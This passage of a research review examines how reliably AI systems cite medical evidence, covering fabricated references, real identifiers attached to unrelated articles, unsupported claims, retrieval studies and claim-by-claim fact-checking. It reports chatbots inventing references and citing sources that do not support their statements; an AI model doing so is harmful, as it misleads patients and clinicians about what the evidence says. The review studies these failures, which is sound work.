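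When few citations contradict their sources, false alarms can outnumber real contradictions even if the judge's false alarm rate is modest, so a person has to review what it flags. Jin and colleagues ran one of their small judges on about 57,000 citations in clinical guidelines from 2015 to 2025, and it flagged about 5% of them as contradicting their sources. They reviewed 100 of the flagged cases and confirmed 32. In some of the others, the claim had been extracted badly or the abstract alone wasn't enough to decide.

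People also miscite, as the 32 confirmed cases show. More than half of these cases concerned how well a treatment works. According to one guideline, exercise before knee replacement improves physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the trial it cited found no lasting benefit over those 12 weeks.

### References that do not exist

Early chatbots often invented references. Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues had ChatGPT-3.5, which could not search the web, write 30 short medical papers (*High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, 2023). Of its 115 references, 47% were fabricated and only 7% were both real and correct in every detail. Among the mental health references, six out of ten were fabricated.

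Published rates of fabricated references depend on how each study distinguishes them from real references cited carelessly. *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli, 2024) counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. By that rule, the rate was 40% for GPT-3.5, 29% for GPT-4 and 91% for Google's Bard.

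The most detailed evidence on mental health comes from Linardon and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews, with plain prompts and no retrieved documents. The model wrote a general overview and a specialised review of digital treatments for each of three disorders: depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance that others barely notice). The researchers then searched several databases for every reference, and checked the relevant journal issue before concluding that a work did not exist.

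Of the 176 references, 35 (20%) were fabricated. The rate was 6% for depression (4 of 68), 28% for binge eating disorder (17 of 60) and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder (14 of 48). Of the 141 references to real works, 64 contained an error such as a wrong year or volume number. The share without errors was lowest for body dysmorphic disorder, at 10 of 34, compared with 41 of 64 for depression.

This pattern fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues that models make more mistakes about facts that rarely appear in their training text, since depression has a far larger literature than the other two disorders. But narrower questions didn't always raise the fabrication rate. For binge eating disorder, it rose from 17% in the general review to 46% in the specialised one, while for body dysmorphic disorder it fell from 32% to 24%. GPT-4o wrote only one review of each kind for each disorder, and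 errors in references within one text may be correlated, so these differences could partly be due to a few reviews with unusually many fabrications. The contrast between depression and the other two disorders is more convincing because it appears in both kinds of review.

Newer models still invent references when they have to rely on memory. On March 10, 2026, Seifi and Seyfi asked three chatbots for recent papers on intensive care for brain injuries and strokes (*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, 2026). They switched off web search and told the models not to fabricate anything. Of the 100 references each model gave, DeepSeek-V3 invented 8, GPT-5.3 invented 27 and Grok-4 invented 50.

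These results don't show steady improvement since 2023, but the request was harder because Seifi and Seyfi asked for papers from 2020 or later in a narrow specialty. Results also varied widely by topic. Grok-4 fabricated none of its ten references on high pressure inside the skull, but nine of ten on a type of bleeding around the brain.

An identifier makes a reference quicker to check, but its presence doesn't show that the reference is real. Each PubMed number belongs to exactly one article, and *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* estimates that software can look one up in under ten seconds, whereas a person takes two to five minutes to trace a reference from its author and year. Some models tend to leave out the identifier when they invent a reference. In Seifi and Seyfi's test, 54% of fabricated references had none, compared with 26% of the others, but DeepSeek-V3 supplied one for every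 reference it made up.

A working link is weak evidence that a cited source exists. In Linardon and colleagues' study, GPT-4o attached a DOI, a permanent link to a publication, to 33 of the fabricated references, and 21 of these links opened a real article on an unrelated subject. A reader who clicked without reading the article's title could have believed the reference was real.

Jin and colleagues found a more extreme version of this when they had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions with citations in seven formats. When the models cited by PubMed number alone, every number led to an article, presumably because most numbers in the right range belong to one. But 96% of GPT-4o's claims and 86% of GPT-5's had no support in the cited article. For example, GPT-5 cited a paper on imaging for keyhole surgery to support a claim about skin moisturisers.

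The team could match 61% to 83% of written-out references to PubMed articles in three medical citation styles, and 45% to 50% in two styles common outside medicine. Some of the unmatched references may be real works with garbled details, or books that PubMed doesn't list. Where a match existed, about half the claims still lacked even partial support (43% to 56% for GPT-4o and 45% to 53% for GPT-5). These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because the judge saw only abstracts and a claim may rest on something that appears only in the full text.

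The two models differed mainly in how much they wrote. GPT-4o made 5 to 7 claims per answer and GPT-5 made 19 to 36, while human experts averaged about 10. In the style where GPT-5 made the most claims, it averaged 36, and only 8 of those had a source that could be matched in PubMed and at least partly supported the claim. GPT-5 gave readers more supported claims than GPT-4o did, but also far more unsupported ones.

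In *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, Dhaimade and Henderson (2026) gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 a specialist exam on gum disease through the ordinary chat websites. The models answered 84% and 87% of the questions correctly when they saw them one at a time. They also often gave bad citations, most of which were fabricated, inaccessible or unrelated to the question. Whether a citation was valid had no relation to whether the answer was right. Only one specialist judged the citations, though there is little room for opinion about whether a source exists.

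Search largely removes the problem of dead links. In a preprint by Wu and colleagues, which tested models from early 2024, 99% of the links from GPT-4 with Microsoft's Bing search worked. Without search, 69% of GPT-4's links worked, compared with between 41% and 62% for three other companies' models. The Internet Archive held old copies of at most 6.5% of any model's dead links, so most of them had probably never worked.

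### Why half the answers can pass when 30% of statements fail

When the cited sources exist, the main problem is that they may not support the claims. *Fluency Without Fidelity* (2026), a follow-up on mental health by Linardon, Messer and colleagues, examines errors in the claims that model-written reviews attribute to their citations. The largest body of data on support comes from the published version of the SourceCheckup study, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025). Wu, Wu and colleagues tested seven models on 800 questions, which produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources.

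Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that no cited source supported. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers contained at least one such statement. Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the figures don't describe what a patient would get today.

The two results for GPT-4o can both hold if the unsupported statements are concentrated in some answers. Otherwise, with 30% of statements failing, almost every answer of any length would contain a failure. The preprint gives enough detail to check this for the older GPT-4 with Bing search. In that test, 69.4% of statements were supported, an answer contained about six statements, and 54.3% of answers were fully supported. If every statement had the same independent chance of support, only about 11% of answers would have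 been fully supported (0.694^6), so the failures must have been concentrated in some answers.

One cause is that GPT-4 gave no source in just over 20% of its answers, although the prompt asked for sources, and every statement in those answers counts as unsupported. If the figure is taken as 20% and all answers are assumed to be equally long, about 87% of the statements in the remaining answers were supported, and 68% of those answers were fully supported.

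If errors were independent, still only about 43% of answers (0.87^6) would be fully supported, so unsupported statements cluster in the answers with sources too. The answers that failed lacked support for about 41% of their statements, or two or three out of six. A likely reason is that a page supports most of an answer if it is well chosen and very little if it isn't.

Support also varied with the source of the question. GPT-4 had written the test questions using patient information from the Mayo Clinic (a large American hospital group), articles for doctors from the reference work UpToDate, and posts on Reddit's AskDocs forum, where the public asks for medical advice. With search, GPT-4 gave fully supported answers to nearly 80% of the Mayo Clinic questions but only about 30% of the Reddit ones. Forum questions tend to be more open-ended than textbook questions, which a single page can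 often settle, and Wu and colleagues suggest that some forum questions contain false assumptions that a model accepts. People who consult a chatbot about their own health write more like forum users than like the Mayo Clinic, so the lower figure is probably closer to what they would have received.

Because unsupported citations tend to cluster within answers, a reader who finds one has reason to distrust the rest of that answer more than they would based on an average failure rate of 30%.

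Overly strict judging explains little of these results. Doctors reviewed 110 of the statements from GPT-4 with search that the judge had rejected and agreed that 105 had no support. Correcting for the other five would raise statement-level support from 69% to about 71% at most. The doctors didn't do the same check on the statements that the judge accepted, so the true figure could also be lower.

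### Newer models with a guideline in front of them

In a more recent and stricter test, *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models the same passages from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Differences in searching therefore could not affect the comparison. For each of 222 questions, a model had to write a short answer and attach an exact quotation to every claim.

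A program checked whether each quotation appeared in the guideline. A language model then judged whether the quotations attached to a claim were enough, on their own, to confirm every part of it. The table gives results for eight of the models as percentages of all the claims each one made. For the last column, the researchers looked for better quotations in the passages each model had received.

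| Model | Claim has an exact quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Full support after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
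| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

The larger models hardly ever misquoted. Their usual fault was quoting too little. Claude Opus 5's quotations gave at least partial support to 97.7% of its claims but full support to only 37.1%. For example, a model might write that adults with diabetes should start a certain drug above a certain blood pressure, but quote only the words that recommend the drug. The reader can't confirm the threshold or the group of patients from that quotation, even if both appear two lines earlier in the guideline.

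The last column separates this fault from the more serious one of making claims that the supplied passages don't fully support. Better quotations raised the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that were fully backed from 37.1% to 85.1%, so the passages contained the evidence for most of its claims, but the model often failed to quote it. For the other 14.9%, the search found no quotations in the passages that fully backed the claim. This remainder ranges from about 7% to 15% for the first six models in the table. It may include claims that came from the model's memory or went slightly further than the guideline did.

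Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini instead often attached no quotation, or one that did not match the guideline's wording, and most of their claims remained unsupported even after a search for better quotations. GPT-5-mini, also a smaller model, had the best score of all, so developers who choose a small model to save money would have to test separately how well it quotes supporting evidence.

These results don't show how much support has changed since early 2024, when the figure for GPT-4 with search was 69%, because the newer test is harder in two ways. Zhang and colleagues treated a whole sentence as one claim, so a sentence with four details failed if the quotation covered only three. SourceCheckup would have split the same sentence into four statements and passed three of them. It also compared each statement with an entire web page, while Zhang and colleagues gave their judge only the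 quotation.

In other ways the newer test was much easier. The models didn't have to find sources on the open web, and GPT-4o-mini had written each question from a particular part of one of the guidelines, so the collection always contained the evidence needed for an answer. It might not contain the evidence needed to answer a real person's question about chest pain, three medicines and a recent operation.

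## Does giving a model medical evidence make its answers more accurate?

To test whether evidence makes answers more accurate or more complete, researchers can ask the same model the same questions with and without documents, and have people with medical training judge both sets of answers. This is more direct than counting supported claims, which doesn't settle the question. Two studies from 2025 ran this kind of test and got nearly opposite results.

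### Chatbots with one good source

In *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025) built six chatbots to answer cancer questions in Japanese. Two searched only the Cancer Information Service, a website that Japan's National Cancer Center runs and that medical professionals write and review. Two answered from Google results, and two had no documents. In each pair, one chatbot used GPT-4 and the other used GPT-3.5.

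The team asked each chatbot 62 questions, half based on pages of the Cancer Information Service and half on Yahoo! Answers posts about subjects that the service doesn't cover. The team told the chatbots to admit when they didn't know. The team defined hallucinations broadly, as invented names, incorrect information and potentially harmful claims without evidence.

| Chatbot | Hallucinations, 31 covered questions | Unanswered, 31 covered questions | Hallucinations, 31 other questions | Unanswered, 31 other questions |
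|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer service, GPT-4 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 31 |
| Cancer service, GPT-3.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 31 |
| Google, GPT-4 | 2 | 17 | 6 | 15 |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 9 |
| No documents, GPT-4 | 12 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| No documents, GPT-3.5 | 15 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

On the covered questions, GPT-4's hallucination rate was 0% with the curated site, 6% with Google and 39% with no documents. For GPT-3.5, the rates were 6%, 10% and 48%. When asked for a hospital in a particular district of Sapporo that treats bile duct cancer, the chatbots without documents listed several, one of which doesn't exist. GPT-4 with the curated site replied that the text it was given had no such information.

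However, the chatbots that used the cancer service answered none of the 31 questions outside its coverage, and the GPT-4 version also failed to answer nine questions that the service does cover. Only 18 of the study's 116 non-answers offered anything further, such as a suggestion to contact a cancer consultation centre.

Some of Google's apparent benefit also came from the chatbots answering fewer questions. On the questions outside the cancer service's coverage, GPT-4 hallucinated 6 times with Google and 11 times without documents. But with Google it answered only 16 of those questions, so 38% of its answers contained a hallucination, about the same as the 35% without documents. GPT-3.5 did worse with Google, hallucinating in 11 of 22 answers, compared with 10 of 31 without documents. These numbers are small, but there is no sign that Google results made the answers more reliable on those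 subjects. When asked which mushroom works best against cancer, both chatbots with Google recommended turkey tail, as GPT-4 did without documents.

One reviewer classified most of the answers and consulted a second reviewer about doubtful ones. The test also favoured the curated site because half of the questions came from its pages.

### Eighteen experts and 200 questions

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, a Yale-led team (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) examined a system with a far larger corpus. It contained 23.9 million PubMed articles, 18 textbooks, a medical reference work, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia. For each question, the system gave the model the 16 highest-ranked passages. The team chose these settings after surveying 35 published studies, so the system resembles what many developers build.

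GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B each answered 200 questions with and without the passages, giving 800 answers in total. Half the questions came from patients who had consulted doctors online, and half from practice material for the American medical licensing exam.

The team judged completeness using must-have statements, which are single facts that an adequate answer has to include. For the question about sertraline and ibuprofen, one might be that the combination raises the risk of stomach bleeding. Clinicians had already marked these statements for the patient questions. For the exam questions, GPT-4o picked them out of experts' explanations, and a medical student who repeated part of this work agreed with 81% of its choices. The 200 questions had 1,924 must-have statements, or nearly ten each on average.

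Eighteen medical students, residents and clinical fellows made 80,482 judgements. They compared each of the 1,924 must-have statements with the 16 passages for its question, which took 30,784 judgements. They also identified which passages each answer cited, checked whether the answer's statements were correct, and checked whether it included each must-have statement. Those who judged the answers didn't know which model had written them or whether it had received passages.

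The search often failed to find the evidence needed. Only 21.8% of the passages contained even part of a must-have statement, and for 31% of questions none of the 16 passages did. Together, the 16 passages covered 40.7% of the must-have statements. Coverage was higher for patient questions (53.6%) than for exam questions (27.8%). An exam question typically describes a patient's symptoms, and the facts that separate one diagnosis from another may look nothing like that description, so a search for similar text misses them.

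Fewer than half of the passages the models cited were relevant. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages it received, and Llama cited about a quarter.

With the passages, the share of GPT-4o's answers that contained no factual error fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The share of answers that included every must-have statement also fell, by 2.5 percentage points for GPT-4o and 2.0 for Llama.

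GPT-4o's drop was 12 answers out of 200, and annotators agreed only moderately on factuality, so this is weak evidence that retrieval makes GPT-4o worse. It is better evidence against a large benefit, because an improvement as large as the one in the cancer study would have been easy to detect.

### How missing passages become missing facts

Kim, Sohn and colleagues then tracked each must-have statement through the system. The table shows how much of the required information the answers contained, with half credit for partial coverage.

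| Evidence for the must-have statement | GPT-4o, without and with passages | Llama-3.1-8B, without and with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Search found it and the answer cited it | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Search found it but the answer didn't cite it | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Search didn't find it | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

The last row shows that Llama included a fact less often when the search missed it than when the model had no passages. Llama could have supplied some of these facts from memory, but it seems to have written about the passages it was given instead. A poor search can therefore cause the model to leave out a warning that it would otherwise have given a patient.

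The first two rows are harder to interpret because a model that mentions a fact is also more likely to cite the passage containing it. The model may therefore cite the passage because it used the fact, rather than use the fact because it cited the passage. The last row doesn't have this problem, since the search finishes before the model writes.

Statements that cited irrelevant passages were more likely to be wrong. Of Llama's statements, 94.0% were correct when they cited a relevant passage, compared with 85.3% when they cited an irrelevant one. The difference was much smaller for GPT-4o, with 97.1% correct for relevant passages and 95.2% for irrelevant ones.

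In one such error, GPT-4o wrote that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose. The study measured how the body processes the drug and didn't examine which dose was safe. In another, someone asked whether poison ivy is contagious. The search returned passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and Llama used some of that material in its answer.

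### Two repairs

The team tried to fix both faults with other researchers' methods. To find more of the right evidence, the system has the model answer the question without documents first, then uses the model's reasoning and answer as the search query. If a patient describes a rash and a fever, for example, the model may name a likely disease, which the system can then search for.

To filter out irrelevant passages, the team trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the experts' 3,200 judgements of whether a passage was relevant to its question. The filter checks the 256 highest-ranked passages and keeps those it classifies as useful, up to a set limit. If it keeps none, the model answers without documents.

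The next table lists nine models in order of how well they did unaided and shows their average accuracy on 2,374 multiple-choice questions from five medical tests. None of these questions was used to develop the repairs.

| Model | No passages | Ordinary retrieval | Repaired retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | 69.9% | 73.3% |
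| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

Every model was more accurate with repaired retrieval than with ordinary retrieval. But ordinary retrieval made six models less accurate than they were without passages, and the two strongest models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4, did no better with repaired retrieval than without passages. On 1,278 published clinical cases from the medical journal *JAMA*, GPT-5.4 scored 85.4% without passages, 80.4% with ordinary retrieval and 84.4% with repaired retrieval. GPT-5.4's one-point drop with repaired retrieval on the multiple-choice tests could be due to chance, but the losses from ordinary retrieval are too large to be explained that way.

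Simple arithmetic suggests why the benefit shrinks as models improve. Passages can rescue a wrong answer or spoil a right one, so

change in accuracy = (1 − p) · r − p · s

where p is the share of questions that the model gets right unaided, r is the chance that passages rescue a wrong answer, and s is the chance that they spoil a right one. Suppose r is 12% and s is 4%. A model that starts at 54% then gains about 3.4 points, while one that starts at 82% loses about 1.1, although the passages are equally good for both. The two effects cancel out at r / (r + s), which here is 75%. Better searching raises r and filtering lowers s, so the repairs move this point upwards. The real values of r and s differ between models, and a strong model's remaining mistakes probably concern obscure facts that are also hard to find.

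Many of the original faults also remained after the repairs. In a check on 27 of the *JAMA* cases with Llama-3.1-8B, 36.3% of the passages cited in its answers were still irrelevant. Using the model's first guess as a search query can also reinforce a mistake. For one child, Llama's first guess was parvovirus, so the system searched for parvovirus and never found the evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis (a bacterial infection spread by ticks).

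### Why the two studies disagree

The corpus is one reason. The Cancer Information Service is a single reviewed site written for the public, so almost anything a search returns from it is at least about cancer and probably correct. The Yale corpus has tens of millions of passages, including the one on a comic-book villain. *HandsOnAid* (2026), a small test of an offline first-aid assistant, also suggests that the contents of the corpus matter. It reports that retrieval improved the answers to four questions and worsened four others, depending on whether the retrieved record followed the Australian and New Zealand resuscitation guidelines.

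But narrowing the corpus doesn't always help. When Kim, Sohn and colleagues limited their repaired system to textbooks, guidelines and a medical reference work, it was less accurate on the *JAMA* cases than with no passages at all. Only the full mixture of sources helped both Llama models on every type of question. A curated corpus has to cover the questions people ask, and the test of the cancer site was designed so that the site covered half the questions.

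The questions differed too. Nishisako and colleagues chose simple questions that a member of the public might ask, which a single page can often answer. The Yale questions required nearly ten facts each on average, and a search that finds four of them can make the model less likely to include the other six.

The studies also scored unanswered questions differently. The cancer study never counted them as hallucinations, and its curated chatbots declined more than half of the questions. Kim, Sohn and colleagues checked for must-have statements as well as errors, so the reply "I don't know" would have contained no errors but missed every must-have statement. The cancer study's design therefore suits a developer who cares only about false statements better than one who also cares about missing advice.

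Model strength probably explains less of this disagreement. Llama-3.1-8B is weak enough to have plenty of room to improve, yet its answers to the 200 questions got slightly worse when it was given passages. Strength matters more for predicting how today's models would do. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes about common cancers without any documents, so the cancer site would prevent fewer errors.

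### Where a strong model still lacks the answer

Exams and published cases mostly test established knowledge, which strong models have largely learned in training. Kim, Sohn and colleagues expect retrieval to remain valuable for information that a model couldn't have learned, such as a recently updated guideline, a hospital's own protocol or a patient's records. The same reasoning applies to a drug approved after the model's training ended.

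Rare cases produced the largest gain. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cases Get Rare*, wrote 639 questions from published reports of unusual patients whom standard guidelines didn't cover. GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly from memory and up to 82% when it could use a collection of 53,617 case reports. The collection included the report containing each question's answer, though the team had changed details such as patients' ages and other illnesses so the model couldn't simply match the text. A doctor with an unusual patient, however, may find that nobody has published a similar case. Even when given exactly the right report, the model made a significant number of errors.

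Search tools had mixed effects on whether models chose current medical guidelines over outdated ones. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions in which one option matched the current guideline and another matched an older version. GPT-5 chose the current advice 79.7% of the time without search, 85.3% with a set of search tools called ToolUniverse, and about 76.6% with another set, Biomni. Neither set changed GPT-4.1's result by more than 1.2 percentage points. In one failure the team examined, the model found the correct guideline, but a web search added other documents that conflicted with it.

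Guan and colleagues also found that models recalled newer guidelines less well, and that this decline was gradual, with no sudden drop when training ended. They suggest that recent advice appears in fewer texts than advice that authors have cited for years. A model can therefore recall a guideline poorly even if it was published before training ended, so retrieval may help with these guidelines as well as later ones.

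Models can leave out parts of an updated recommendation even when they are given the evidence for it. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the old recommendation and the evidence from the updated guideline for each of 1,709 changes. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, recognised 98.0% of the changes and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6% of cases, but it included every part of the change in only 77.9%. In a typical failure, a model adopted the new treatment but left out a condition on who should receive it.

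Some of these gaps are harmless, because advice can omit a detail and still be sound. To see how many mattered, two clinicians reviewed 300 answers, most of them from a small model, Qwen3-4B. They judged 144 incomplete, and 61 of those clinically wrong as well. Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence slightly reduced outdated advice but didn't measurably increase the share of complete answers.

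The case for retrieval is stronger for local protocols, because a general model may never have been trained on them. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an on-device assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Its corpus held a relevant passage for 96.5% of questions, yet retrieval slightly lowered average answer quality, more so for more capable models. This is likely partly because the device had room for only three passages, so the model could receive only part of a multi-step procedure and faithfully repeat just that part. The developers kept retrieval because it was decisive when the corpus contained a local protocol or dose that the model lacked.

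Average accuracy can hide this kind of benefit. If 95 of 100 questions concern common knowledge and distraction makes the model slightly less accurate on each, the average may fall even though the other five answers change from a wrong dose to the right one. Those five corrections may matter more to patients than the small losses on the other questions. Developers could search for evidence only when the model is likely to need it, but Kim, Sohn and colleagues note that this remains difficult to predict.

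Developers may also overestimate what retrieval will add. *MDIA* (2026) describes a diagnostic system tested on conversations with clinicians. It attributes 62.8% of the system's zero scores to gaps in the model's knowledge. One gap was an update to American advice on preventing infections of the heart's lining. The developers expect a search of curated guidelines to add three to five percentage points, but they haven't measured the gain. Guan and colleagues' results suggest it could be smaller or even negative, depending on the search tool.

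### Harm from what the answer leaves out

These studies mostly count errors without measuring how badly each one could hurt a patient. The NOHARM benchmark from Wu and colleagues does measure this. It contains 100 cases in which a doctor at Stanford sought a specialist's written advice, and 1,000 variations on them. Three physicians independently rated each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on whether it was appropriate and how much harm a mistake about it could cause.

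For a simple urinary infection, the appropriate actions include a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when the patient should come back. Leaving out that advice counts as an omission, even if the answer cites a good source for the antibiotic. Inappropriate actions include an unnecessary scan and an opioid painkiller.

Across 20 general models and four clinical tools that use retrieval, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Every system was safer than an adviser who did nothing, whose inaction would have left potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

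These percentages come from a strict grading scheme and don't measure injuries to real patients. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of its task. But grading alone can't easily explain the direction of the result, because Wu and colleagues graded wrong recommendations just as strictly.

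The four retrieval tools had the lowest error rates. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Yale results, because the tools are finished products with their own instructions as well as their own sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evidence. When Wu and colleagues prompted the systems to be complete, the general models improved and the retrieval tools got worse. This suggests that some of the tools' advantage came from already having instructions to give thorough advice. Wu and colleagues didn't evaluate the citations.

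Retrieval can reduce omissions if the search returns a warning that the model would otherwise leave out, but the type of source matters. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) reports that general prose mentions a drug's benefits about twice as often as its safety limits, and that models show the same imbalance but official American drug labels don't. A system that searches mostly articles could therefore find plenty of evidence that a drug works but miss warnings about which patients shouldn't take it. Adding drug labels to the corpus might help, although the system would still have to find the right part of the label.

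A doctor who reads the model's answer won't necessarily add what it left out. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians worked through cases of the same kind, some with help from GPT-5.4. Their plans were better with the model's help, but the physicians often left out appropriate actions it had suggested. Plans that combined all of the model's recommendations with the physicians' own would have scored higher than either the physicians or the model did.

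## Can checking an answer claim by claim remove the remaining errors?

A model given good evidence can still write a false statement. Atomic fact-checking is meant to catch false statements in a model's draft by comparing each claim separately with the evidence. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, built a version for medicine and tested it on 215 questions.

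### One draft, five statements

Suppose a woman asks how her 78-year-old mother should take alendronic acid, a drug for osteoporosis (brittle bones). A RAG system drafts this invented answer:

"Your mother should take one 70 mg tablet once a week, in the morning, with a full glass of plain water. She can have breakfast ten minutes later. She should stay upright for at least 30 minutes after taking the tablet."

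The model splits the draft into statements that each make sense on their own. The system then runs a new search for each statement, and the model checks it against the passages found.

| Statement | Passage found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The dose is one 70 mg tablet once a week. | 70 mg once weekly | True |
| 2. She should take it in the morning. | On getting up, before any food or drink | True |
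| 3. She should take it with plain water. | With a full glass of plain water | True |
| 4. She can have breakfast ten minutes later. | Wait at least 30 minutes before eating | False |
| 5. She should stay upright for at least 30 minutes. | Do not lie down for at least 30 minutes | True |

Statement 4 fails, and the mistake matters because food stops the body from absorbing most of the drug. The model rewrites the statement as "She should wait at least 30 minutes before breakfast", and the system searches and judges again. Vladika and colleagues allow up to three rounds. The model then rewrites the whole answer with the correction, and the system shows the best-matching passage beside each statement.

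Searching again for each statement helps because a search for the original question may return mostly pages about what the drug does, while a search for statement 4 is more likely to find the line about breakfast. In the tests by Vladika and colleagues, these new searches caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms than reusing the first set of passages.

Some statements concern only the patient, such as her mother's age. *MedScore* (2025) notes that no outside collection of medical texts can verify these. Vladika and colleagues therefore let the checker use the question as evidence, so that it doesn't reject a statement merely because no guideline mentions it.

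### How many errors the check catches

In the main experiment, GPT-4o carried out every step. The team refined the instructions using 50 questions on prostate cancer. They then tested the system on 60 new questions about prostate and breast cancer, 40 real cases from a tumour board (a meeting where specialists plan cancer treatment) and 65 neurology questions from another research group. A typical answer contained seven statements.

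Four doctors judged the 60 new questions independently, and a fifth broke ties. One medically trained scientist, supervised by a doctor, judged the tuning questions and the tumour board cases.

| | Tuning questions | New cancer questions | Tumour board cases | Neurology questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty statements caught | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
| Flagged statements that were really faulty | 66% | 100% | 85% | 86% |
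| Answers improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 7.7% |
| Answers made worse | 8% | 0% | 7.5% | 3% |

The system caught 78% of the faulty statements on the questions the team had used for tuning, but only about half on the others. The lower figure is a better guide to how it would perform on new questions.

Checking helped most with the tumour board cases, where 20 of 40 answers improved and three got worse. These drafts contained more mistakes because no guideline passage covered the whole case. For 53 of the 60 new cancer questions, the checker found nothing to change.

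According to the paper's abstract, the method detected up to 80% of hallucinations, a figure from another model, MedGemma 27B, on the tuning questions. GPT-4o detected 50% on those questions, 38% on the new cancer questions, 25% on the tumour board cases and none on the neurology questions, although hallucinations were rare in all four sets.

Wrongly flagging a correct statement does little damage if the model rewrites it as another correct statement. GPT-4o usually did this, but some open models didn't. Llama 3 70B wrongly flagged only a few statements, but half of its rewrites of them were false. OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical model, made 10% of answers worse and improved only 4%.

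The prompts also affected the balance between missed errors and false alarms. Adding four worked examples raised the share of faulty statements caught from 44% to 78%, but lowered the share of flagged statements that were actually faulty from 95% to 61%.

Showing the source beside each statement worked less well than readers might expect from the table above. GPT-4o ranked the right passage first 75% of the time and in its top three 92% of the time.

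The whole process uses about ten times as many tokens as the first draft, so it is slower and more expensive. A simpler method called self-refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own draft, sometimes did better. On AMEGA, a benchmark of 20 patient cases with a checklist of points from guidelines, GPT-4o's score rose from 25.4 to 26.5 with fact-checking and to 28.3 with self-refine. Fact-checking helped the small model Llama 3.2 3B more, raising its score from 20.2 to 24.6, compared with 21.0 for self-refine. Self-refine may have helped GPT-4o more because a general revision can add missing points, while fact-checking only corrects what the draft already contains.

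### Checking against a patient's record

Guidelines can't confirm what happened to a particular patient. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checked summaries of hospital stays against each patient's medical notes. In one case, a model wrote that doctors had given a man a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. According to his notes, they had done it for a procedure, and the checker flagged the statement.

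To test the system, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours judging 13,290 statements about 100 patients. On summaries written by a model, the system agreed with the clinicians' joint verdict on up to 92.7% of sentences, while individual clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7%. Most of these sentences were supported, which makes high agreement easier to reach. Among the sentences that at least one clinician had marked as not supported, the clinicians agreed only 31% of the time. That figure is bound to be lower because it excludes the sentences everyone accepted, but it still suggests that clinicians often differ on what counts as an error.

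Chung and colleagues treat everything in the record as true. If a doctor once entered the wrong diagnosis and others copied it into later notes, the checker will find plenty of support for it.

### Linking the evidence before writing

Another approach is to link claims to their sources before the model writes anything. The system in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* uses a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) built from reference works and 4,512 PubMed records on six rare diseases. Each fact taken from a paper is stored with that paper's PubMed number. All 203 papers the system cited were real and relevant.

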